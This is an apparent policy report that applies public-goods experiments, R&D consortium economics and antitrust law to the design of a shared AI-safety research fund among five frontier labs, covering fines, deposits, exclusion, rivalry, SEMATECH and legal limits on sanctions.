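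A longer game doesn't solve the problem. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested fixed groups of four over 30 rounds. Some groups had no punishment, and others had one anonymous chance to punish in each round. In a third set of groups, players kept the same identification numbers throughout and could punish each other back and forth within a round for as long as they could afford to.

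| Rounds 16 to 30 | Average gift | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Open punishment and retaliation | 12.5 | 24.3 |

Open punishment produced nearly as much giving as anonymous punishment, but feuds wiped out most of the benefit, and earnings weren't significantly higher than with no punishment. Feuds between labs could do far more harm than the loss of tokens in an experiment, for instance if labs withdrew from joint tests or publicly attacked one another's safety records. This risk is the best argument for having someone other than the members do the punishing.

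### Who pays for enforcement

Punishing a free rider benefits the whole group. *When Punishment Pays* explains that a player who contributes to the project but leaves the punishing to others, known as a second-order free rider, does better than one who does both. If enough players do this, nobody punishes and free riding on the project itself returns.

Suppose one of the five labs gives nothing, and making it contribute its 100 units next year would cost 50 units in legal work and negotiation. That contribution would be worth 40 to each of the other four labs. None would spend 50 alone to gain 40, but if they split the cost, each pays 12.5 and gains a net 27.5. If the work cost only 10, any of the four would gain by paying for it alone, but each would prefer that another did.

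Institutional punishment avoids this problem by collecting the money before anybody knows who will default. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi let players in groups of four pay into a separate fund for penalising the lowest giver. Cooperation rose when the penalty was a multiple of what players had paid in. People who had little trust in others put more into the fund than trusting people did. This is encouraging for labs, since companies that doubt their rivals' promises may be the most willing to pay for enforcement.

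*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* compared a prepaid pool of this kind with individual punishment after the event. Given the choice, more players used the pool. In rounds where players could also punish members who contributed to the project but not to enforcement, use of the pool rose further and individual punishment fell, but the groups' overall efficiency also fell. This suggests making enforcement a small part of the membership fee, so that no lab can pay for the research without also paying for enforcement.

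The five labs could afford a fair amount of enforcement. If each spends 10 of its 100 units on it and puts the other 90 in the pot, each earns 180. If each would give half its budget without enforcement, each would earn 150, so enforcement is worth up to 25 units per lab.

Fines should not fund the enforcement body. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* pooled four experiments in which 3,099 people decided how to divide $20 with somebody else. They were less likely to divide it evenly when the outsider who could punish them earned money by punishing. Dividing $20 is very different from paying annual dues, but paying the enforcement body a fixed fee avoids the risk at no extra cost.

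### Whether members will accept a sanction

People often dislike sanctions until they have seen a group without them. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group that let members punish and reward one another and one that didn't. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% had joined it and were giving nearly everything they had, while members of the other group gave almost nothing. If a fund's members reject fines at the start, it could schedule a second vote after two years of payments.

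Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) had groups vote on formal fines, peer punishment or no sanctions. The formal scheme had a fixed cost, which affected how people voted. They chose peer punishment surprisingly often and used it effectively. Peer punishment and fines too small to deter a selfish player were both more efficient when the players had voted for them. The labs should therefore vote on the sanction themselves, even if a foundation has already drafted a good one.

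Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) studied a stricter arrangement in groups of four. Players first decided whether to join a body that would make its members contribute everything, and those who joined then had to agree unanimously to set it up. Most of the bodies that were set up included all four players. When somebody stayed out, the others often refused to go ahead, even when they would have earned more with the body than without it. An organiser who plans to start with three or four labs shouldn't assume that they will tolerate a free rider just because they would gain by going ahead.

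### Exclusion

Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2005) let groups of 16 vote after each round on whether to expel anyone. Expelled players went to a second group, where they had less money to play with. Contributions in the main group rose close to the maximum and stayed there until near the end of the game, although the groups expelled few people.

For labs, exclusion works only if the fund can keep its results from non-members. Suppose it can, and that all five labs are giving 100. An expelled lab then earns 100 a year instead of 200, the same as if the other labs had stopped contributing. Exclusion is therefore as strong a deterrent as a general collapse, but it does far less damage because the other four labs keep contributing and earn 160 each.

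Each remaining lab still loses 40 a year compared with full membership, so the remaining labs will be tempted to readmit the excluded lab on easy terms. The rules should state the price of readmission in advance, such as the missed dues plus the fine.

Exclusion can also harm people outside the fund, which the game leaves out. A lab without access to shared safety work may release a less safe model, and its users and the public will bear part of the harm. A fund should therefore keep sending every lab warnings about serious dangers, and penalize labs that do not pay by withdrawing voting rights, technical support and early access to tools. If a lab cares little about losing these, the fund will also need a deposit.

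### Rewards

A bonus of more than 0.6 for each unit contributed removes the temptation to withhold, just as a fine does, but the costs are very different. If all five labs contribute everything, the fund must pay more than 300 units in bonuses every year, whereas with a fine that nobody incurs, it pays only for monitoring.

Rewards are still useful alongside fines. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment consistently worked better when players could also reward one another, although rewards improved the model's predictions only modestly. Rewards also reduce the fine needed. If early access to a new tool is worth 0.3 to a lab for each unit it contributes, a fine that is certain to be imposed needs to exceed only 0.3 instead of 0.6.

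For the five labs, I would start with a private reminder, then automatically deduct a modest fine from the deposit. If a lab still doesn't pay, the fund would suspend its member benefits until it does. According to the 2019 review, free riders sometimes respond to light penalties but not to harsh ones, which is a reason to begin gently. An independent body should make these decisions for a fixed fee, partly because competition law limits what rivals can agree to do to one another.

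| Sanction | Applied to the five labs | Cost | Information needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | One lab stops sharing staff or data with a lab that hasn't paid | Falls on both labs | What each lab gave | Feuds, or attacks on labs that have paid |
| Fine set by rule | More than 0.6 per missing unit if detection is certain, 1.2 if it is 50% | Monitoring and appeals, which all five fund in advance | Audited payments, and an estimate of how many defaults go unnoticed | The lab resigns, or the fund fines a lab by mistake |
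| Deposit | Just over 60 units for five years of dues at 20 a year | Money the labs can't use in the meantime | Whether a lab has left or owes money | Labs refuse to join |
| Exclusion | The lab earns 100 a year instead of 200 | 40 a year to each remaining lab, and more risk to the public | Who has paid, and who is using the results | No effect if the research is public; members readmit the lab too easily |
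| Reward | A bonus above 0.6 per unit, or benefits of the same value | More than 300 units a year in cash if every lab gives everything | What each lab gave | The money runs out, or pays for gifts the labs would have made anyway |

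## Allowing for rivalry, and for players that are firms

The calculations so far assume that a lab cares only about its own earnings. Competing labs also have reason to care about each other's earnings, because a lab with a better or cheaper model can take customers from the rest. A payment rule that works when a lab considers only its own earnings may fail when the lab also considers how much it helps its competitors.

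### The extra cost of helping a rival

The rivalry weight, β, is how much a lab counts its rivals' average gain as its own loss, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Each lab then tries to get the highest value of:

own earnings − β × rivals' average earnings

In the five-lab example, a unit put in the pot still costs the giver 0.6. It also pays 0.4 to each rival, and the giver counts 0.4β of that as a loss, so the full cost is 0.6 + 0.4β. For any marginal return:

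cost of giving one unit = 1 − *m* × (1 − β)

Rivalry therefore has the same effect as a lower marginal return. If β is 0.5, a lab has only as much reason to fund research that returns 0.4 as a lab without rivals has to fund research that returns 0.2. If β is 1, a lab loses the full value of each unit it gives, however valuable the research is, because a better tool helps the lab and its rivals equally and the two effects cancel out.

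Rivalry discourages contributions less when a project has a funding threshold. The test facility, for example, costs 150 units and is worth 60 to each lab, with a refund if pledges fall short. If the other four labs have pledged 30 each, a pledge of 30 from the fifth completes the total and leaves every lab 30 better off. That last pledge is worth 30 × (1 − β) to the fifth lab, which is positive unless β is 1.

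Without a refund, each of the four rivals loses its 30 units if the project fails. Completing it then improves each rival's position by 60, and the last pledge is worth only 30 − 60β to the fifth lab. If the weight β is above 0.5, that lab would rather let the project fail and its rivals lose their pledges. Refunds made only a modest difference in some of the student experiments, but they matter much more to rivals.

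| Rivalry weight | Cost of giving one unit | Chance of another year needed if a breach ends all giving | Chance needed if a breach leads to exclusion | Value of the last pledge with a refund | Value without a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 30 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 48% | 44% | 22.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 78% | 56% | 7.5 | −15 |
| 1 | 1.0 | No chance is enough | 62.5% | 0 | −30 |

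The two middle columns show why the choice of sanction matters more between rivals. If one lab withholds its budget and everyone then stops giving, that lab and its competitors each lose 100 a year, so at a weight of 1 the lab is indifferent to this sanction. If the others instead keep giving but shut it out of the results, it loses 100 while they lose only 40 each, so exclusion still hurts it.

Fines also need to rise, but only up to a point. If the fund always detects a missing payment and the fine money leaves the group, a fine of slightly more than 1 per missing unit is enough at any rivalry weight. The cost of matching rises much faster. The foundation that had to add 1.5 units for each unit from a lab would have to add 4 at a weight of 0.5 and 9 at 0.75.

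Rivals are also less willing to accept an unequal split of the bill. Suppose three of the five labs are asked to pay 50 each for the facility and the other two pay nothing. A lab whose payment completes the total gains 10, but its rivals gain 35 on average, so it refuses to pay if its rivalry weight is above about 0.29. An organiser who would accept three paying members among friendly labs may need all five to pay if the labs are competitors.

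### Paying players by rank

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) put students in nearly the same position as labs with a rivalry weight of 1. In the experiment, 120 economics students played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round. Each player had 60 tokens a round, and the marginal return was 0.5.

A third of the students received their earnings in cash as usual. Another third received cash according to how their earnings ranked in the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Each group's total was fixed at $4 a round, so a player could gain only at someone else's expense. The last third received their earnings in cash as usual but also learned their rank.

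| | Budget given, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average, all rounds | Players giving nothing in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 56% | 48% | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Ordinary payment, rank shown | 46% | 23% | 9% | 23% | 65% |
| Payment by rank | 33% | 9% | 5% | 13% | 92.5% |

Rivalry clearly reduced giving, and faster than the formula alone would suggest, since theory predicts zero giving in all three versions. Andreoni used the differences between versions to separate confusion from kindness and concluded that each explained roughly half of ordinary cooperation. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* also attributes about half of cooperation to confusion, but it attributes the whole decline in giving to players becoming less confused, whereas Andreoni attributed it to kind players becoming disappointed.

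The middle row is the most useful for a fund. Players were told how their earnings ranked, and although rank did not affect what they were paid, average giving fell by about half. A fund would be unwise to publish a comparison of how much each lab has gained from the shared research. A list of contributions is different, because free riders rank first by earnings but last by contributions.

### Joint research between competitors

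Industrial economists have a more detailed theory of why rivals might do research together. In the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its production cost. A share of every saving also spills over to the other firm. (Their symbol for this share is β, but it isn't the rivalry weight.) The firms then choose how much to produce:

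unit cost = starting cost − own research − spillover share × rival's research

A rival's research gives a firm part of the cost saving for free, but it also lowers the rival's own costs, so the rival will produce more. In this model the two effects balance when the spillover share is exactly 0.5, so a rival's research helps the firm when the share is above 0.5 and harms it when the share is below.

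Firms that decide separately ignore these effects on each other. If they set their research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, they take the effects into account. Cooperation therefore reduces research when spillovers are small and increases it when they are large. The figures below apply the model's formulas to an invented market. (The demand slope is 1, the research-cost coefficient is 2, and the highest price any customer would pay is 100 above the starting cost.)

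| Spillover share | Research by each firm, deciding separately | Research by each firm, deciding jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.75 | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

Published safety research probably belongs near the bottom of the table. In a later correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect generic research done before any product exists to spill over more than applied development. They add that members of an agreement can raise the spillover share by communicating better.

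That makes it risky for firms to share results without also agreeing on budgets. Suppose each firm's research already lowers the other's costs by half as much as its own, and the firms agree to share all their results but still set their budgets separately. Each cuts its research from 22.2 units to 14.3. Even counting what it receives from the other firm, each gets the benefit of 28.6 units instead of 33.3. If the firms also agree on their budgets, each gets the benefit of 80 units.

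Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, describe this as a general result of the theory. Of the four arrangements economists usually compare, a joint venture that lets each member decide how much to contribute produces the least effective research, and one with committed funding produces the most effective. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, restate a similar finding from their 1992 work with Muller, that customers pay lower prices and firms earn higher profits when all firms both share fully and coordinate their investment than when they do only one. The five labs should therefore agree on what each will pay before they share their research.

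The theory fits this case imperfectly because it generally assumes that every firm joins, and it models research that lowers costs instead of research that prevents accidents. Joint research can also be a cover for fixing prices. Sovinsky found that a policy change reduced the probability of joining a research venture by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, which is consistent with some ventures having been used to collude. Competition law limits how a fund can deal with this risk.

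The two-firm model without spillovers gives a rough estimate of 0.5 for the rivalry weight, because a rival's cost saving takes away half as many sales from a firm as an equal saving of its own would add. With five firms in the same market, the estimate is 0.8. The weight would be lower for labs whose products differ.

These figures apply to research that helps a lab cut its prices or win customers. Research that prevents a disaster serious enough to shut down every lab doesn't take customers from any of them, so its weight should be close to zero. A joint fund can therefore reduce rivalry by choosing projects of this second kind, without changing how the labs feel about one another.

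### When profit-seeking labs hold back unaided

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other labs soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

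In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety advances at a steady pace, slower than a company's top speed. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

"Racing" means always developing at full speed. "Pacing" means that companies that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety does. If one company is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait. The leader may not wait at all if safety is too far behind.

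When the risk is the same at any distance ahead of safety, two limits determine the outcome:

lower limit = (1 − speed of safety) × (effect of own progress on profit − effect of rival's progress)

upper limit = (1 − speed of safety) × effect of own progress on profit

Suppose safety moves at half of top speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. The limits are then 0.5 and 1. Below a disaster risk of 0.5, the companies can't sustain pacing. Between the limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. (Risk is per unit of time, and a unit is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability.)

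Strong rivalry makes labs less willing to pay into a common pot, but it can make mutual restraint easier to sustain. If a rival's progress reduces profit at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the upper limit stays at 1. When two companies cancel out most of each other's progress, they gain little from racing, so they give up less by slowing down together.

Between the limits, though, a firm does worse by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival who never stops racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each needs to believe that the other will too.

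Secrecy makes that belief harder to hold. AI companies often have internal models that outsiders haven't seen, and a company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With a discount rate of 3, which the two economists use in several examples, their formula gives the longest delay in discovery that pacing can survive:

| Disaster risk | Longest delay before a rival notices |
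|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units of time |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay. A joint fund could pay for them.

The model can't predict what labs would give to a fund, because it assumes safety advances without anyone paying for it. It does show that the research could also make pacing easier to sustain. If safety moved at 90% of top speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies could sustain pacing at a much lower level of risk. Companies that also cared about harm to the public would find pacing easier still. However, the model covers only two companies, and if there were five, each would have more rivals to watch.

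### From students to companies

Most of the evidence on voluntary giving comes from students playing for a few dollars, whereas an AI lab has a finance department, shareholders and far more money at stake. Andreoni expects people outside experiments to be more cooperative than his students in some respects, because experiments deliberately remove social influences, but he accepts that kindness often requires a greater sacrifice in real life.

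Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser found in 2008 that raising the stakes of a public goods game didn't significantly change contributions or punishment. Their higher stakes were still trivial compared with a corporate research budget, so the result mainly shows that the findings from student experiments don't depend on tiny payments.

In a 2004 experiment by Ernst Fehr and John List, chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students in a game where one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Explicitly threatening a penalty reduced the amount returned in both groups, while senders who could have made such a threat but chose not to got more back. This supports sending a private reminder before imposing any fine. However, the executives were making personal decisions, and a manager who gives away shareholders' money has to justify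 it to a board.

A 2003 review by Tim Wildschut and co-authors found that groups generally compete harder than individuals in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Since committees decide most corporate budgets, this is a reason to forecast lower contributions from labs than the average among students, at least until the labs have agreed on binding terms.

A small number of players doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Andreoni notes that in experiments where players set prices or output as competing firms, four or five are enough to bring prices down to competitive levels. Five labs may be able to watch one another easily and still compete away any advantage they share. Their long relationship helps only if a lab that withholds its contribution this year expects to lose something for it next year.

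Companies don't seek only profit, because the people who run and staff them also care about the effects of their products. Askell and colleagues assume pure profit-seeking as a kind of worst case, and they warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. A fund's rules should work for a selfish member without implying that every member is selfish.

The direction of the effects found in students probably carries over to companies better than the amounts do. Companies, like students, are likely to give more when the return is higher and when they can see that others are paying.

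### SEMATECH and its dues

American chip makers provide a more direct test. In 1987, 14 of them formed SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to improve how US companies made chips. According to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, its budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the US Department of Defense paid just under half. Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

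The minimum and maximum dues favoured large companies. A member with $50 million in sales paid 2% of its sales, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff. Executives at several smaller companies said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of members and non-members. They considered two reasons for joining:

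- **Commitment:** members promise to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to the others. Total research spending should rise.
- **Sharing:** members stop paying separately for the same work. Total spending should fall, although nobody ends up with less research.

They estimated that SEMATECH cut its members' total research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year, which was 9% of the industry's research spending. This favours the sharing explanation.

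Their model also gives a rough marginal return for a real consortium, SEMATECH. If all 14 members were the same size and shared research replaced their own, a fall in their research spending equal to 1.4% of sales implies that each dollar SEMATECH spent saved every member about 8.6 cents. With the government match, a dollar of dues paid for two dollars of research, so it returned about 17 cents to the member that paid it and $2.40 to the 14 members together.

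This is a public goods game with an *m* of 0.17, lower than the 0.4 in the five-lab example. Membership was well worth the price, but no member had a reason to pay more than it had to. Irwin and Klenow likewise say that sharing requires a minimum contribution, because members would otherwise give almost nothing.

The estimate is shaky. When Flamm and Wang reran the original data, they found that two sets of results had been swapped and that one reported effect of −1.04 percentage points should have been about −0.01. They were able to reproduce another version of the estimate, −1.53. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the results less precise. Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but that this doesn't establish why companies joined or whether the subsidy was justified. For example, sharing research can increase a company's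 spending if it makes the company's own projects more productive.

For AI safety, a fall in spending could be good or bad. Five labs that stop building the same test suite separately can use the money for something else. But if they simply spend less on safety, the public may lose the protection of having several teams check the same problem. That is another reason to require members to keep up their own safety budgets.

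### Who left, and what happened when the subsidy ended

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three members objected to its shift from developing manufacturing processes towards giving grants to equipment suppliers, whose share of the budget grew from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. In the terms of the game, the marginal return had fallen for these companies, but their dues hadn't.

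Members had to give two years' notice, which protected the budget from sudden withdrawals but didn't stop dissatisfied companies from leaving. The labs' fund would need a similar notice period and a rule requiring members' consent before its research programme changes substantially.

SEMATECH also tried to keep its benefits for members. Equipment makers that developed products with its help couldn't sell them to other companies for a year, and members had exclusive use of its knowledge for two years. Non-members and equipment makers strongly criticised the restriction on sales, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991, but members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. Early access therefore lasted longer than full exclusion, which was hard to maintain even when the rules allowed it.

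Share prices give some evidence of rivalry. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan, who found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but did little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. One plausible explanation is that competition forced chip sellers to pass on their savings through lower prices, while companies that bought chips kept the benefit. A lab that mostly sells access to its models would be closer to Intel than to IBM.

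SEMATECH's members paid more after federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 than they had before, which suggests that the match had not been holding the consortium together. This fits the estimate above, in which a dollar of dues would still have saved the members about $1.20 in total without the match. A temporary subsidy may therefore be enough to start a fund for the labs, provided members have time to see what they get from it.

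### Consortia in Japan

Flamm and Wang's evidence comes from a single consortium. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied many government-sponsored consortia formed in Japan between 1980 and 1992, and could match about 145 of them to company data. They counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project.

As the theory predicted, consortia did better when more knowledge could spill over between members and somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets, though the second result was less reliable statistically. Consortia also seemed most effective when they concentrated on basic research. An earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), found that companies that often took part spent more on research and got more from it, whereas the estimate for SEMATECH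 was a cut in spending.

The weak effect of competition shouldn't reassure the labs very much. The Japanese government tried to bring together companies with complementary skills, and members often weren't direct rivals, whereas frontier labs sell similar products to many of the same customers. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, much of which nobody would patent.

### Vehicle makers and the Health Effects Institute

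The Health Effects Institute, a US non-profit founded in 1980, studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry have typically each provided half of its core funding. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two major studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry critics had questioned the studies, and the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings.

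The institute's subject resembles AI safety more than chip manufacturing does, because most of the people harmed by exhaust fumes are neither the manufacturer nor its customers. The rivalry weight should also be low, since learning that exhaust is dangerous gives a car maker little advantage over its rivals. Fierce competitors have jointly funded the research for decades, as the theory predicts for research of this kind.

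But car makers had another reason to pay. The Clean Air Act barred them from using emission controls that posed an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed research that regulators would believe. An AI lab without a similar obligation gets less from independent research on its models, and may prefer not to fund findings that could count against it.

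## Enforcing the rules lawfully among competitors

An agreement among five labs on dues, fines and expulsions is a deal between competitors, so antitrust (or competition) law applies. Labs can generally bind one another to pay for shared research and withhold the fund's own benefits from a member that doesn't pay. They take a much bigger legal risk if they cut a lab off from business outside the fund or agree to limit what any of them develops or sells.

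### How US law treats an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". From Felstead's account, a court deals with a case in roughly this order:

1. It looks for an agreement. A lab that decides alone to stop lending engineers to a defaulter hasn't made one.
2. It asks whether the agreement is of a kind that is always banned. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal "per se", which means that good motives are no defence.
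3. It judges most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, not by whether competition is good for the public.

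The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can sue, and a private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports one such suit, accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers.

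Research ventures get milder treatment under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government can limit damages to the actual loss. If customers prove a loss of $10 million, the members owe $10 million instead of $30 million. Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason protection covers people "making or performing a contract", so the labs should sign a written agreement.

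The Act doesn't protect exchanges of cost, sales or price figures that the venture doesn't reasonably need. A fund that bases dues on revenue should therefore have an outside accountant collect the figures and tell each lab only its own bill. The Act also generally excludes agreements that require members to do other research outside the venture, so a rule requiring each lab to keep up its own safety budget wouldn't have the Act's protection. A foundation might do better to ask each lab separately for that promise, as a condition of its grant.

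### Which sanctions are safe

| Sanction | Legal risk in the US | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Dues, and a deposit the lab forfeits by leaving | Low | A written contract, with notice to the government |
| Fine for a missing payment | Low under antitrust law, but a court may not enforce an excessive fine | A fine no larger than the loss it makes up for |
| Publishing who hasn't paid | Low if the statement is true | Check with the lab first, and publish nothing about prices or release dates |
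| Expulsion, or loss of the fund's tools | Low at first, but higher if a lab can't compete without them | Written grounds, a hearing, an appeal and a price for readmission |
| Joint refusal to sell a defaulter computing power or data | High | Each lab decides alone |
| Agreement to delay new models | High for a bare pact, lower if a standards body applies a published safety test | A legal requirement |

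In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a case in which a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member. It declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Five frontier labs that own the only widely accepted safety test would have a weaker defense than the cooperative had. They should also give any lab they expel a hearing. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut off two outside dealers' telephone and wire connections without explaining why or letting the dealers respond.

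Boycotts outside the fund carry more legal risk, even for a good cause. In the 1930s, American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They enforced this with inspectors, tribunals and heavy fines, much like a well-designed sanctioning scheme, but the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in 1941.

Contract law also limits the size of a fine. US courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. In the five-lab game, each missing unit costs the other four labs a total of 1.6. The labs could defend a fine of 0.6 or 1.2 per unit as compensation, but a court might well strike down the 2.4 needed when the fund detects only a quarter of defaults. The necessary fine stays below the loss only if the fund detects more than 37.5% of defaults, which is another reason to collect dues in cash.

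### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits reach consumers, provided that the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills.

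Competitors whose combined share of the relevant market is above 25% can't use the automatic exemption. Five leading labs would probably exceed that share and have to justify their agreement on its own merits. The regulation also requires that all parties have full access to the final results. A fund that wants to stay close to the regulation's terms should punish a defaulting member by suspending that member's votes and technical support before withholding any findings.

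European officials seem unlikely to welcome an agreement that reduces competition. In September 2026, Law360 ran the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Whether the labs need an exemption

Felstead thinks that courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, including shared tests and incident reports. His concern is that uncertainty deters labs from trying. In 2025 he proposed four remedies:

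- Congress could amend the 1993 Act to cover temporary pauses in development, if they respond to a specific danger and go through a transparent, time-limited process that others can review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about serious AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.
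- Labs could ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed project.

The old guidelines as written would not have helped much, because frontier labs could rarely meet either of their tests. They presumed a collaboration lawful if its members together held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A business review has limits too. The department may decline to answer, a favourable answer doesn't bind it later, and private parties can still sue.

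Felstead (2026) made the case again in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, published on the legal site Lawfare. He suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 joint evaluation to publicly released models because they feared scrutiny over unreleased ones. He also saw a political opening, since Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had voted against withdrawing the guidelines.

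By September, though, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, makes the economic argument that companies allowed to agree on a pace of innovation would pick the most profitable one, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best one for the public.

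The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed one, and one expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance or prompt business reviews.

Most of this argument is about slowing down AI, so much less of it applies to a fund that only pays for research. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Felstead's own analysis also suggests this. The labs could sign a contract, notify the government under the 1993 Act and request a business review without waiting for Congress. If they also want to agree to pause development, they should do so in a separate agreement, so that a challenge to the pause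 doesn't bring down the fund.

**Guidance in 2026.** On 23 February, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidelines for collaborations between competitors (law firm Wiley, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). They were still working on the update in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Anyone drafting a fund in December 2026 would be safer assuming that neither the guidelines nor an exemption will arrive in time.

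### Two industries that policed themselves

In 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US chemical makers' association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but the association didn't require outside inspections and in practice didn't expel companies that failed to follow the codes.

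Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of the programme in 2000, using pollution records from thousands of plants. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A heavily polluting company could improve its image by joining, and faced no penalty if it then did little.

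Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care plants polluted more than comparable plants, but had far fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion costs the company a great deal, whereas routine emissions mostly harm neighbours. The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave its members more reason to comply. US nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

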